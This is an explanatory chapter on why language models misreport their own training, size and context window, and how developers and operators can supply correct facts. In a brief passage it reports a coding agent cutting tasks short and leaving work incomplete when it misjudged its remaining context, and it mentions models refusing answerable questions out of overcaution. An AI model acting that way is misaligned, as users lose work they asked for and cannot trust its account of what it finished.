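Even when it is true, "I was trained with RLHF" gives a checker very little information. It is equally true of InstructGPT and Llama 2, and it leaves out rejection sampling and the model that wrote the training replies. It is more useful to ask whether the reward came from people, another model or a program, and who wrote the demonstrations. The answers may still be invented, but the checker can compare their claims with a technical report.

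### Whether a model could find out by introspection

A model could in principle report something about its training that it had not learned from text, if the training had left a trace it could access. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on *introspection*, which here means a model's access to facts about itself beyond what its training text contains. None of the experiments discussed here asked models to identify their training recipes.

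Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. For example, they asked a model to predict the second character of its own completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". They fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. If both relied only on those examples, the first model should have had no consistent advantage.

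Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time about itself, and Llama was correct 36.6% of the time about GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

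The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models couldn't beat a basic guess when predicting features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, slightly below the 76.5% GPT-4o achieved when predicting Llama's. Without special training, models did poorly on the main tasks too, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's later finding that models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves.

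Later work has made the broader case for introspection less certain. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models judged features of language, such as grammar. A model's judgments seemed to match its own internal probabilities better than they matched another model's, but this was largely because similar models behave alike. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on whether models can access their own inner states mixed.

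A more direct test is to change something inside a model and check whether it reports the change. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the *activations* (the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text) of eight open-weight models. In matched trials, called shams, he left the activations alone. In both kinds of trial, he asked the models whether their computation had changed. Without the shams, a model that always answers yes would appear to detect every change.

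None of the eight models could reliably tell altered trials from shams. The largest set of trials had 11,216 pairs but used only two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison of all eight had only 508 usable pairs, and some models often failed to give a report that the software could score. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

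The original models still contained usable traces of the alteration, although they didn't report it. Ferrara trained a simple classifier on the activations of each model, and it detected the change in 95.8% of held-out cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for Mistral-7B, where chance was 50%. He also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. The copy correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams, using changes it had not seen in training.

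Other models can report some changes without special fine-tuning. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked the model which one. When they made a strong change at the first layer, the base model, which had no post-training, was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. When they made the change at a later layer, accuracy was 37.7%.

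This is a real ability to report an internal change, but it may not require much self-knowledge. A simple classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the sentence's location was easy to recover from the activations, so reporting it doesn't necessarily mean the model has wider access to its own computation.

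### Why predicting behaviour would not reveal the recipe

Models can also misdescribe something they have just done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another worked out that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

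Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do the arithmetic separately. This is one small example, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. But a model's stock account of RLHF could arise in the same way, from text about how people train assistants. Training is also harder for a model to report on than addition, because it ended before the conversation began.

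A model can predict its own behaviour well without knowing how it acquired that behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may have internally simulated a reply and then worked out the property they were asked about. To predict that the second letter of its reply would be "u", a model would only need to arrive at "Fuji" and take the second letter. This requires only the finished weights, whatever data and algorithm produced them. The researchers considered even a correct statement such as "I am GPT-4o" unlikely to come from introspection, because a developer probably put the name in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

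In another experiment, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself, using 1,000 samples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour. Where the model's behaviour changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly adjusted to the change without any new examples of self-prediction. But they didn't test whether the model could tell that it had been fine-tuned, or that the samples came from Claude.

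A model's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to how it was trained, because different training can produce similar results. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards could work like correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. Such a model could predict its own maths answers perfectly without being able to identify which rewards its developer had used.

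In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same base model, one with PPO and the other with DPO. They would use the same human preferences for both and remove any text that names either method. They would then ask each copy many times, in different words, how it was trained. If each copy named its own method more often than the other copy did, the answers would contain some information about how the models were trained.

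The researchers would also need to show the copies' replies to an outside model and ask it to identify the training method. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model seemed to report its own temperature setting, but another model could infer the setting equally well from the prompt and the generated text. If the outside model could distinguish PPO from DPO as well as the copies did, the result would show only that the two methods affect the copies' writing differently.

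## Making a deployed model give correct answers about itself

A model has no dependable way to work out its own specifications, so someone has to supply them. A developer can supply them during post-training, in the system prompt or through the API. An operator that builds a product on another company's model usually controls only the prompt and the tools.

### Facts in the system prompt

The quickest fix is to put the correct facts in the system prompt, so that the model only has to restate them. An operator could write: "You are the Acme help assistant, running on Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. In this product you can handle 200,000 tokens at once, including your reply. Anthropic has not published your parameter count. If someone asks about any other specification, say that you don't know and give the address of our help page."

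Anthropic does something similar in the Claude apps, but for fewer fields. Its 9 November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 gives the model's name, the identifier that programs use to call it and its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic tells Claude to say it doesn't know and direct the user to the support site when a user asks about pricing or message limits. It also tells Claude to answer questions about the API with a link to the developer documentation. If Opus 5 follows these instructions, a user who asks about its context window will get a link instead of a figure.

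Anthropic's updates to the system prompts in its Claude apps do not apply to the API, so companies that use Claude through the API have to write their own prompt. They have few published examples to copy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that, as of July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their frontier models, and DeepSeek and Meta disclosed none for the services they hosted themselves. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, started publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025 and still had a public repository for them in August 2026.

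The added text uses tokens in every request. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a 100-token passage adds $800 to the cost of a million requests. Caching can lower the price, but the passage still takes up space in the context window.

Keeping the text up to date is often harder than paying for it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it changed the Opus 5 prompt in at least four places: the lists of public models and API identifiers, the description of the top tier of models, and the notice about redirected requests. If it had missed one, the prompt would have contradicted itself. Some passages also become unnecessary. Willison noticed that an earlier Claude prompt had a passage to stop the model from denying that Donald Trump was president. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.7, whose training text ran to January 2026 and covered his return to office.

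An operator can avoid some of this work by having software fill in the facts. Anthropic's prompt already has a placeholder for the current date. A similar placeholder for the model's name could take its value from the setting that selects the model, so the two would always match.

The context window needs the same treatment because it can depend on where the model runs. Opus 5 has a million-token window on Anthropic's own API, but according to Anthropic, users of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to select a separate variant to get it. So a prompt that states the window size correctly on one platform could be wrong on another.

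A prompt can also give a model false information about itself. In 2025, xAI published a prompt for Grok that, according to a copy on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, included the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." xAI may have meant that Grok could search for recent posts and news. But the model's weights do not update themselves, and xAI gave November 2024 as the cutoff for Grok 3. A model that repeated the line would have misled anyone who asked about its training data.

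A correct line in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Both gpt-oss models gave the wrong cutoff even though their template has a line for it, but the host may have left that line out. An operator should test the finished prompt with the same repeated questions a checker would use.

Developers should not put confidential figures in a prompt, because users can often get the model to repeat the prompt. Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of Claude's tools, but Claude listed them when Willison asked for an exact copy. If a company wants to keep a parameter count secret, the prompt should state only that the company has not published it.

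### Token counts from the API

The API can also add figures to the model's context. Anthropic calls its version *context awareness*. In the system prompt of every request, the API states the total number of tokens available. After each tool call, it adds an update, for example that the conversation has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Operators don't need to turn this on.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, four models receive these figures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 get a total of one million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 get 200,000. The total matches the window available to the request, so it is more reliable than a number someone typed into a prompt months earlier.

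Anthropic introduced the counts to help models manage long tasks, but they also give the model the correct size of its context window, which it can repeat to users. However, they cover only the context window, and the API updates the remaining amount only after a tool call. In a long chat without tools, the model has the total but no current count, so it has to estimate if a user asks how much space is left.

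Most of Anthropic's later models don't receive the counts. The documentation excludes Opus 4.7 and every later Opus model, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Fable and Mythos. An operator that upgrades from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 therefore no longer gets the figure automatically, although both models have a million-token window. If users ask about the window, the operator has to add its size to the prompt.

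Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional feature for these later models. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The API then shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left.

In Anthropic's example, a developer gives a model a budget of 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. The task takes three requests. The first uses 5,000 tokens, the second 6,800, including a tool result, and the third 7,200, which leaves 81,000. The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but the budget counts only the new material. The budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it to finish what it is doing.

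A task budget is a target for token use, not a context window. In the security example, the model's context contains the figures 100,000 and 81,000, but its window could be a million tokens. If a user asked how much text the model could handle, it might give one of the smaller numbers. An operator that uses task budgets should state the context window separately and label it clearly.

### Cognition's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5

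Information about its limits can change how a model works as well as how it answers. Cognition moved its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and described the results in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Near the end of its context window, the model began to summarise its progress and finish tasks more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when plenty of room remained, which Cognition called "context anxiety".

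The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It also wrote more notes to itself as it approached the limit. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell, partly because the notes sometimes left out important details of the task.

Cognition first tried to stop the model from cutting tasks short by putting instructions at the start of the prompt. These weren't enough, so it added reminders at the end too. It also enabled a test version of the million-token window but capped Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model stopped cutting tasks short.

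Anthropic's documentation suggests why this might have worked. If the API stated the full million-token window, it would report 820,000 tokens remaining after a model had used 180,000, instead of 20,000. But this explanation is only an inference, because Cognition doesn't mention the API's counts and the documentation is from a year later. It also doesn't account for the underestimates, which an accurate count should have prevented. The model may have estimated between updates, or it may have used the counts poorly.

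This is one company's account, and Cognition published no data on how often the model underestimated or by how much. It reported that the rebuilt Devin scored 12% better on its tests of junior developer work, but that figure covers every change in the rebuild. Nolan's *Fortune* article *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) repeats the observations but adds no independent test.

Cognition's remedy could also make the model's answers about itself less accurate. If a Devin user asked about the limit, the model could say it was a million tokens, although Cognition's software capped it at 200,000. Stating the real cap in the prompt would correct the answer but might bring back the rushed work. An operator in this position could instead have ordinary software show users the limit, without putting it in the model's context.

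### Identity examples in post-training

A model has no access to the facts in a prompt when someone runs it without that prompt. To get the same answer in every setting, a developer can add the answer to the post-training data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source chatbot that people can train themselves, is a well-documented example.

A guide to nanochat on Mintlify, a documentation site, describes a process that starts with the developer writing a file of facts about the model. The sample file gives a name, a creator, a context window of 2,048 tokens and a size of about 570 million parameters. A larger language model then uses the file to write conversations, 1,000 by default. A script varies the topic, the kind of user, the length and the greeting.

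Each training example is a short conversation. In the guide's sample, the user writes "Hi! Who made you?" and the assistant's reply starts "I'm nanochat, created by Andrej Karpathy". An example about size could pair "How many parameters do you have?" with "About 570 million." The developer mixes these conversations with ordinary ones during supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to give such replies. Varying the wording of the questions matters because users ask the same thing in many ways. Google's fix for Bard's Gmail claim, for example, blocked one wording of the question but not another.

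The guide estimates that writing a thousand conversations costs $0.10 to $0.25 with one of Google's Gemini Flash models and $5 to $10 with GPT-4 Turbo. Training the model on them costs more, and the developer has to train it again to correct a fact. An operator without access to the weights can't use this method unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

The developer also has to choose how much identity data to include. The guide recommends starting with equal weights for identity conversations and general chat, and raising the identity share to 75% if the model gets its identity wrong. It warns that too much identity data may make the model less helpful in general, but gives no measurements of this effect.

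The model that writes the conversations can introduce errors. In one conversation from nanochat's identity data, the assistant dates the project to January 2025, but Karpathy announced it in October 2025. A person should check the generated numbers and dates against the original file before training, because the new model may learn wrong ones just as easily.

### How derived models inherit false facts

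Identity examples can cause errors when someone reuses them for another model. Silberstein's *Hello model!*, a chapter of an online book about building a chatbot, shows the first conversation with a nanochat model he had trained himself. The model's reply to "hello" gave its name as nanochat, its builder as "King Andrej Karpathy", its version as "d32" and its training cost as about $800.

The answer mixes true and false details. "d32" is correct, because Silberstein trained a version with 32 layers. Karpathy created nanochat, but he did not train this copy. The stated cost is probably what Karpathy paid for his own 32-layer model, and it would be right for Silberstein's only if the two spent about the same. If Silberstein had used the same examples for the 20-layer version he trained earlier, "d32" would have been wrong too.

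The same thing can happen when a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant. Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of tax questions and releases it under a new name. The tax data contains little that would change the answer to "Who are you?", so the new model may still say it is Llama.

The developer's changes determine which inherited facts remain true. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the parameter count almost the same but can make the old name and knowledge cutoff wrong. Removing layers changes the size, and some kinds of further training extend the context window. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's replies, almost none of the large model's specifications apply to the small one, but it may learn to repeat them. This may explain why the 3-billion-parameter model output that it came from Llama 3.1 405B.

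To prevent such errors, the developer of a derived model can search the training data for other models' names and figures and remove or correct them. It can also add examples that state the model's correct identity. Testing without a system prompt is important because a prompt that supplies the new name can hide an old identity that reappears when someone else hosts the model without that prompt.

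### Search and documentation tools

Product lists and prices change too often for training data to stay up to date. A search tool can supply current facts, but the model has to search when it needs to, find the right page and report its contents correctly. Searching also uses tokens and delays the answer.

Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* tested this informally in September 2026 by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the newest flagship Claude model. ChatGPT correctly answered Claude Fable 5.1. Claude, the only one asked about its own product family, answered Opus 5, and Gemini named Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

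The journalist had search enabled, but Claude also said the iPhone 17 was Apple's newest series after the iPhone 18 Pro had come out. It correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. The journalist pointed out that search can fill a gap only if the model recognises that it needs to search. The article doesn't show whether Claude searched before each answer.

Claude's answer about its own family may have had a different cause. It placed Fable 5.1 in a higher "Mythos" tier, but described that tier as closed to the public and said a small number of trusted organisations were using Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's 30 October prompt for Opus 5 contains nearly the same statement about an older model, Mythos Preview, but lists Fable 5.1 among the public models. If Claude had a similar prompt in September, it misread a correct answer that was in its context. This can't be confirmed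 because Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts it uses with search on. Tom's Guide reported only one answer per chatbot, so the test doesn't measure how often each makes such mistakes.

The operator can reduce these risks by requiring the assistant to look up every question about itself and limiting the lookup to the developer's documentation. An open web search is a poor choice because it can return results like the "MechaHitler" meme, which Grok 4 found when it searched for its own surname.

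### Copying facts from documents

A model can get a fact wrong even with the right document in its context. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, measured this for model cards, the documents that describe a model's design, data and uses. They gathered the files of 48 popular models on Hugging Face, removed the existing cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones. They told Gemini to use only these files, cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

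Of the 48 cards, 26 (54%) had no errors, and each of the others had one to three wrong sections out of 34. In total, about 31 sections (roughly 2%) were wrong, but many sections contained no information that could be wrong.

In about 60% of the errors, the card misstated the source it cited, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were claims that the files didn't support. The rest involved files that the judges could not check or sources that disagreed. For example, the configuration file for the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens, but the paper gives 250,680. For OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the card lists 80 audio channels, a figure from the paper, but the configuration file sets 128.

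These error rates are approximate because language models judged the cards. The two main judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 settled disagreements. Toma and colleagues classified the reported errors by type but did not check each one against the files.

The study had Gemini write about other models, so it does not test self-description. But a documentation tool also relies on a model restating facts from a file. A short answer about one figure may be easier than a full model card, so the 2% rate can't be applied directly. Conflicts between sources would still cause problems, because accurate copying does not show which of two official figures is right.

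An operator can resolve such conflicts in advance with a small, human-checked table of specifications that has one row per model. When a user asks about the context window, the serving software looks up the running model's row and returns the figure with its date. The model then doesn't have to know its own version or choose between pages. Someone still has to update the table, but one table can serve all the operator's products.

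### Training a model to abstain

If a developer hasn't published a figure, no prompt or search can supply it. The model can still say, "Anthropic has not published my parameter count." This is more useful than "I don't know" because the user learns that looking further is unlikely to help. An operator can write this answer into the prompt, as in the Acme example, and change it if the developer later publishes the number.

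A developer can also train the model to abstain without being prompted to. One way is to ask it many questions about itself, find the ones it can't answer reliably, and add training examples in which the assistant says it doesn't know. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, since scoring that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing. Both methods require access to the weights and someone to decide which questions the model should be able to answer.

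If the training examples cover too few wordings, the model will still guess when a user phrases the question differently. If they are too broad, it may decline questions it could answer. GPT-5 was similarly overcautious about older financial facts in Qian and colleagues' test. To limit overcaution, the training data should pair similar questions that need different responses. For example, a Claude model should decline to state its own parameter count but still answer that Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters.

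No published study appears to measure how well such training works for questions about a model's own specifications. A developer that tries it should count both correct and wrong answers before and after training, because a model that refuses every question gives no wrong answers.

### Choosing an option for each field

Most deployed models need a combination of these methods, because some facts about a model are fixed and others change during a conversation.

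| Field | Suitable option | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and developer | Post-training examples, repeated in the prompt | They rarely change and should hold without a prompt | Derived models inherit them |
| Exact version | System prompt, filled in by the serving software | The software has a record of which model it is running | The user may switch models during a conversation |
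| Published parameter count | Post-training examples or system prompt | It stays the same for a given model | The answer may confuse total and active parameters |
| Undisclosed parameter count | A statement in the prompt that it is unpublished, or training to abstain | There is no figure to supply | The model may refuse questions it could answer |
| Context window | API count, or a prompt filled in for each platform | It can differ between platforms and plans | The model may give a task budget instead |
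| Tokens left | API count | It changes with every message | Many newer Claude models don't receive one |
| Knowledge cutoff | System prompt | The developer can state how far the model's knowledge is reliable | The prompt may be vague or wrong |
| Training recipe | Documentation tool | It is too long for most prompts | The model may misstate the source |
| Current models, prices and plan limits | Documentation tool or checked table | They change often | The model may not look them up |

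## What happens when people rely on the answers

The harm from acting on a model's false description of itself depends on the decision. Someone who relies on a false context limit may waste an afternoon, while a false statement about a model's origin can lead to a public accusation or appear in a lawsuit.

### Planning work around a false context limit

A model can overstate or understate its context window, and overstatements are easier to notice. Suppose someone wants to search 400,000 tokens of contracts for clauses that contradict each other. The model gives its window as a million tokens, but the limit is 200,000. Through Anthropic's API, the request fails with an error and the user loses a few minutes. In a chat app that drops the oldest text as new text comes in, the user could paste the contracts over several messages and get a fluent report that covers only the later ones.

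If a model understates its context window, the user gets no error message. If the window is a million tokens but the model answers 200,000, the user will probably split the contracts into three parts, since two would leave no room for the replies. With three equal parts, two thirds of all pairs of clauses are in different parts, so the model never processes them together. Its replies would not reveal the contradictions it missed.

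Few cases are documented. One user on OpenAI's forum took ChatGPT's answer about its context limit as proof that the company's 128K figure was false. Cognition found that a model cut tasks short when it underestimated how much context it had left. No one appears to have measured how much work people lose by planning around a false limit.

### Accusing a company of passing off another model

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. In one exchange, Spark appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it. When a user asked for API details, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. People speculated that Spark was ChatGPT under a new name. iFlytek denied this in 2023 and said that models trained on similar public data, including pages with OpenAI links, can give similar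 answers.

Spark's answers fit both explanations. A product that secretly ran on ChatGPT might name OpenAI, but so might an independent model that had been trained on web pages about ChatGPT. The link is little additional evidence, because those pages would often contain both the name and the link.

Other cases show more clearly how little such an answer proves. When users asked Google's Gemini-Pro about itself in Chinese, it replied that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Google's Bard also named Baidu as its developer, and kept doing so when the user switched to English. Few people would conclude from these answers that Google was secretly using Baidu's model.

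An accusation against 01.AI, the company that developed Yi-34B, rested on better evidence. A developer pointed out that the model used the architecture of Meta's Llama with two tensors (named blocks of weights) renamed, and that 01.AI had not credited Meta. Anyone can check the claim about the architecture in the model's files, but a company can use another model's architecture and still train its own weights.

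### How many models misidentify themselves

Li and colleagues tested 27 models, including GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and three versions of Spark. They collected questions about identity from the internet and used a language model to reword them, producing a set of 77. Some of the rewording changed the language, so models from English-speaking countries got questions in Chinese and Chinese models got questions in English. A language model then sorted the replies into six kinds of confusion, such as naming the wrong creator or linking to another company's API. The researchers stopped testing each model after its first confused reply.

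Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) gave at least one reply that the researchers counted as confused. This figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply, because a model that failed once in dozens of questions counts the same as one that always fails. The researchers also counted vague descriptions of a model's purpose and claims to abilities the model lacks, so some of the seven may not have named another company. Wrong claims about a model's creator made up 63.13% of the cases they recorded.

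The count of seven is slightly uncertain because the paper's text reports two confused models among the 12 proprietary ones, but a table lists three, which would raise the total to eight, or 29.63%. The later analysis of causes covers only six models, probably because the researchers left out Hailuo AI, which was confused but had no API they could use.

Li and colleagues recommend better fine-tuning partly because none of the four fine-tuned models was confused. But all four were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Even if 30% of such models were confused, as in the pretrained group, a sample of four would contain no confused models about a quarter of the time.

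Spark passed the test. It answered every question about its identity with the same reply, which gave its correct name and developer. This doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because a company can teach any underlying model the right name or put it in the system prompt.

### Separating hallucination from copying

To find out why the models were confused, Li and colleagues compared how they wrote. If a model claims to be ChatGPT but writes very differently, they reasoned, it is probably not ChatGPT under another name. They gave the models questions from HC3, a dataset of answers by people and by ChatGPT, and counted how often each part of speech appeared in the replies. They measured the distance between two models as

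*d* = √ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech *i*. Suppose one model's words are 30% nouns, 20% verbs and 50% other words, and another's are 25%, 22% and 53%. The distance is √(25 + 4 + 9), or about 6.2 percentage points.

Two sizes of GPT-2 were close, at a distance of 0.9 on the study's scale. Some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, were also close, but they differed clearly on other parts of the dataset. The confused models wrote differently from the models they were confused with. Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying.

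The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the confused products were probably not passing on another model's replies unchanged. A company could still have fine-tuned a copy of another model's weights, since fine-tuning can change how a model writes, or trained its own model on another model's replies. Even a system prompt that asks for short bullet points could change the mix of nouns and verbs.

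The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith. They classed using another company's API while claiming to own the model as malicious behaviour, which they excluded from the study. That was the suspicion about Spark, so nobody can use the study to clear a company of it.

A rough calculation shows how strongly a wrong name suggests that a product secretly runs on another company's model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products secretly run on a competitor's model, and testers can get 80 of them to name the competitor. If 26% of the other 900 also name another company, that adds 234, so only 80 of the 314 products that name another company are secretly using its model. With these figures, a wrong name raises the probability from 10% to about 25%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. The 26% comes from the study and may be too high because of the broad definition,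 and the other starting figures are invented.

### How users react to a wrong identity

A company can lose users when its model gives a wrong identity, even if the company copied nothing. Li and colleagues used the online platform Credamo to survey people with experience of language models, paying each of them $1. They removed rushed, illogical and duplicate responses, which left 208 of the original 244. Of these 208 respondents, 64.4% were between 18 and 30, and about half were from Asia.

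The survey covered seven kinds of task, such as writing, education and entertainment. Respondents first selected the tasks they would use a model for, making 591 selections in total. They then read about one type of error at a time and selected the tasks they would still use the model for. Two of the error types were unrelated to identity.

| What the model gets wrong | Selections left | Change |
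|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: it claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 | 510 | −13.7% |
| Consistency: it answers the same question in two different ways | 424 | −28.3% |
| Capabilities: it claims an ability it lacks | 387 | −34.5% |
| Creator: it names the wrong developer | 381 | −35.5% |
| Name: it claims to be another model | 376 | −36.4% |
| Relationship: it claims a false connection to a company | 370 | −37.4% |
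| Profile: it describes its purpose or version wrongly | 367 | −37.9% |
| Reference: it gives a link to another company's service | 351 | −40.6% |

The number of respondents who would use a model for education fell the most, from 113 at first to 37 after a false claim about a relationship. The number who would use one for entertainment rose from 65 to 85 after a false claim about capabilities. Li and colleagues suggest that users may find such mistakes amusing. Some respondents may also have chosen entertainment because they no longer trusted the model with anything serious.

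When asked about the cause, 74 of the 208 respondents blamed incorrect identity information in the training data and 71 blamed errors in the model's design or operation. Another 62 thought the model might have plagiarised other models. Almost half were disappointed with the company, 41 were disappointed with AI in general, and 61 did not change their attitude.

This survey measures how much trust people lose after they see an error, not how often they believe an error they haven't noticed. Each scenario made clear that the model was wrong, but someone who reads a false parameter count in a chat usually gets no such warning. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and they may act differently when they have work to finish.

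To measure how often people accept a wrong answer without noticing the error, researchers could give two groups the same long document and the same chatbot. The chatbot would tell one group its correct context window and the other group a false one. The researchers would then count how many people in each group looked up the limit and how many planned their work around the figure they were given.

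### Dismissing a real substitution

Someone who knows that models often misidentify themselves can wrongly dismiss every complaint about a swapped model. Gao and colleagues found differences in output in 11 of 31 Llama services, which is a good reason to check such complaints, even though compressed weights could also explain the differences.

Asking those services for the model's name would probably have missed many of the differences. A compressed copy of Llama would most likely still call itself Llama, and a small Llama model served in place of a large one might too. A host hiding a swap could also write the expected name into the system prompt. A correct name is therefore weak evidence that the host is serving the right model. Gao and colleagues compared output, so their results can't show how often a model's own answer would have revealed a change.

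An unexpected name can also be correct without anyone having done anything wrong. For example, if a user selects one of Anthropic's Fable models and gets the answer "Opus 5", the request may have been redirected to that model, so it makes sense to check for a redirect before complaining.

To test for a swap, the user needs a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own API or weights they run themselves. They send the same prompts to the trusted copy and the suspect service, with the same settings. They also collect two batches of replies from the trusted copy to see how much its answers normally vary.

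Suppose a user asks for the name of a city 200 times in each batch, and the trusted copy answers "Paris" 118 times in one batch and 124 in the other, while the suspect service does so 61 times. The difference is much too large to be chance, but it could still come from compression or a hidden system prompt. The user should therefore compare several kinds of prompt and ask the host what it is running.

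The name a model gives can help the user choose what to compare it with next. If the suspect service gives its name as a Qwen model, the user can run the same comparison with that model. A close match on many prompts would be much stronger evidence of a swap than the name alone.

### Citing a chatbot for its own size or data

A saved transcript is good evidence of what size a chatbot gave for itself on a particular day, but not of its actual size. This difference is easy to miss when a researcher copies the figure into a table, because it looks just like a published specification.

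There seems to be no well-documented case of a paper citing a chatbot as the source for that chatbot's parameter count. But some documents give sizes without a source, so readers can't tell whether they came from a developer, a rumour or a chatbot. The Authors Guild's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI gives roughly 200 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 and 1.75 trillion for GPT-4. Li and colleagues list 175 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, without saying where each figure came from. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 can't be the source of either GPT-4 figure, because it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", as quoted in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* by Alter, Bird and colleagues (2023) against OpenAI and Microsoft.

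The table by Li and colleagues also gives Google's Gemini 1,560 billion parameters. Google trained an earlier model, LaMDA, on 1.56 trillion words, so someone may have mistaken a word count for a parameter count. A reference beside the figure would let readers check this guess.

People can also base further claims on an unsourced size. Right after giving parameter counts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Authors Guild argues that the increase in the models' power suggests a similar increase in their training data. It then infers that OpenAI must have trained GPT-4 on one or more very large collections of pirated ebooks. But a more powerful model doesn't necessarily need more books, and the parameter counts can't strengthen the argument if no one can confirm them.

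A chatbot's answer about its data carries the same risk. Anyone who cited Bard's statement that it used Gmail data would have repeated a claim that is very probably false. Once an article or court filing repeats such a claim, a chatbot with a search tool can find that document and present it as outside confirmation.

### Alleging in court what a model was trained on

At least two groups of authors have quoted ChatGPT's answers about its training data in copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The Authors Guild and 17 fiction writers filed their complaint in September 2023. After listing statements by OpenAI, they wrote that "ChatGPT itself admits as much" and quoted an answer from January 2023. According to that answer, it was possible that some of the books used in training were under copyright, and likely that some were "not authorized to be used".

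The quoted answer doesn't name a book or dataset. Its first claim would be a safe guess for almost any model trained on large amounts of web text. Its second claim is about permission, and the text of a book rarely shows whether permission was given. The complaint also leaves out the question, so readers can't tell whether it was leading.

Alter and colleagues, twelve nonfiction writers, quoted a more specific answer in December 2023. They wrote that ChatGPT had confirmed soon after its release that *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*, by the plaintiff Julian Sancton, "is included in my training data". The answer began with "Yes", which suggests that the question had already named the book.

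Someone could test how reliable that "Yes" is by asking the same question, in new conversations, about 20 books published after the model's cutoff and 20 titles that don't exist. If the model also claimed to have trained on many of these, its answer would be almost no evidence that it trained on Sancton's book.

Alter and colleagues also allege that OpenAI later recalibrated ChatGPT not to reveal details of its training data. If ChatGPT did stop answering such questions, OpenAI could have been concealing those details or trying to stop the model from inventing answers, so the change alone can't show whether the earlier answers were true.

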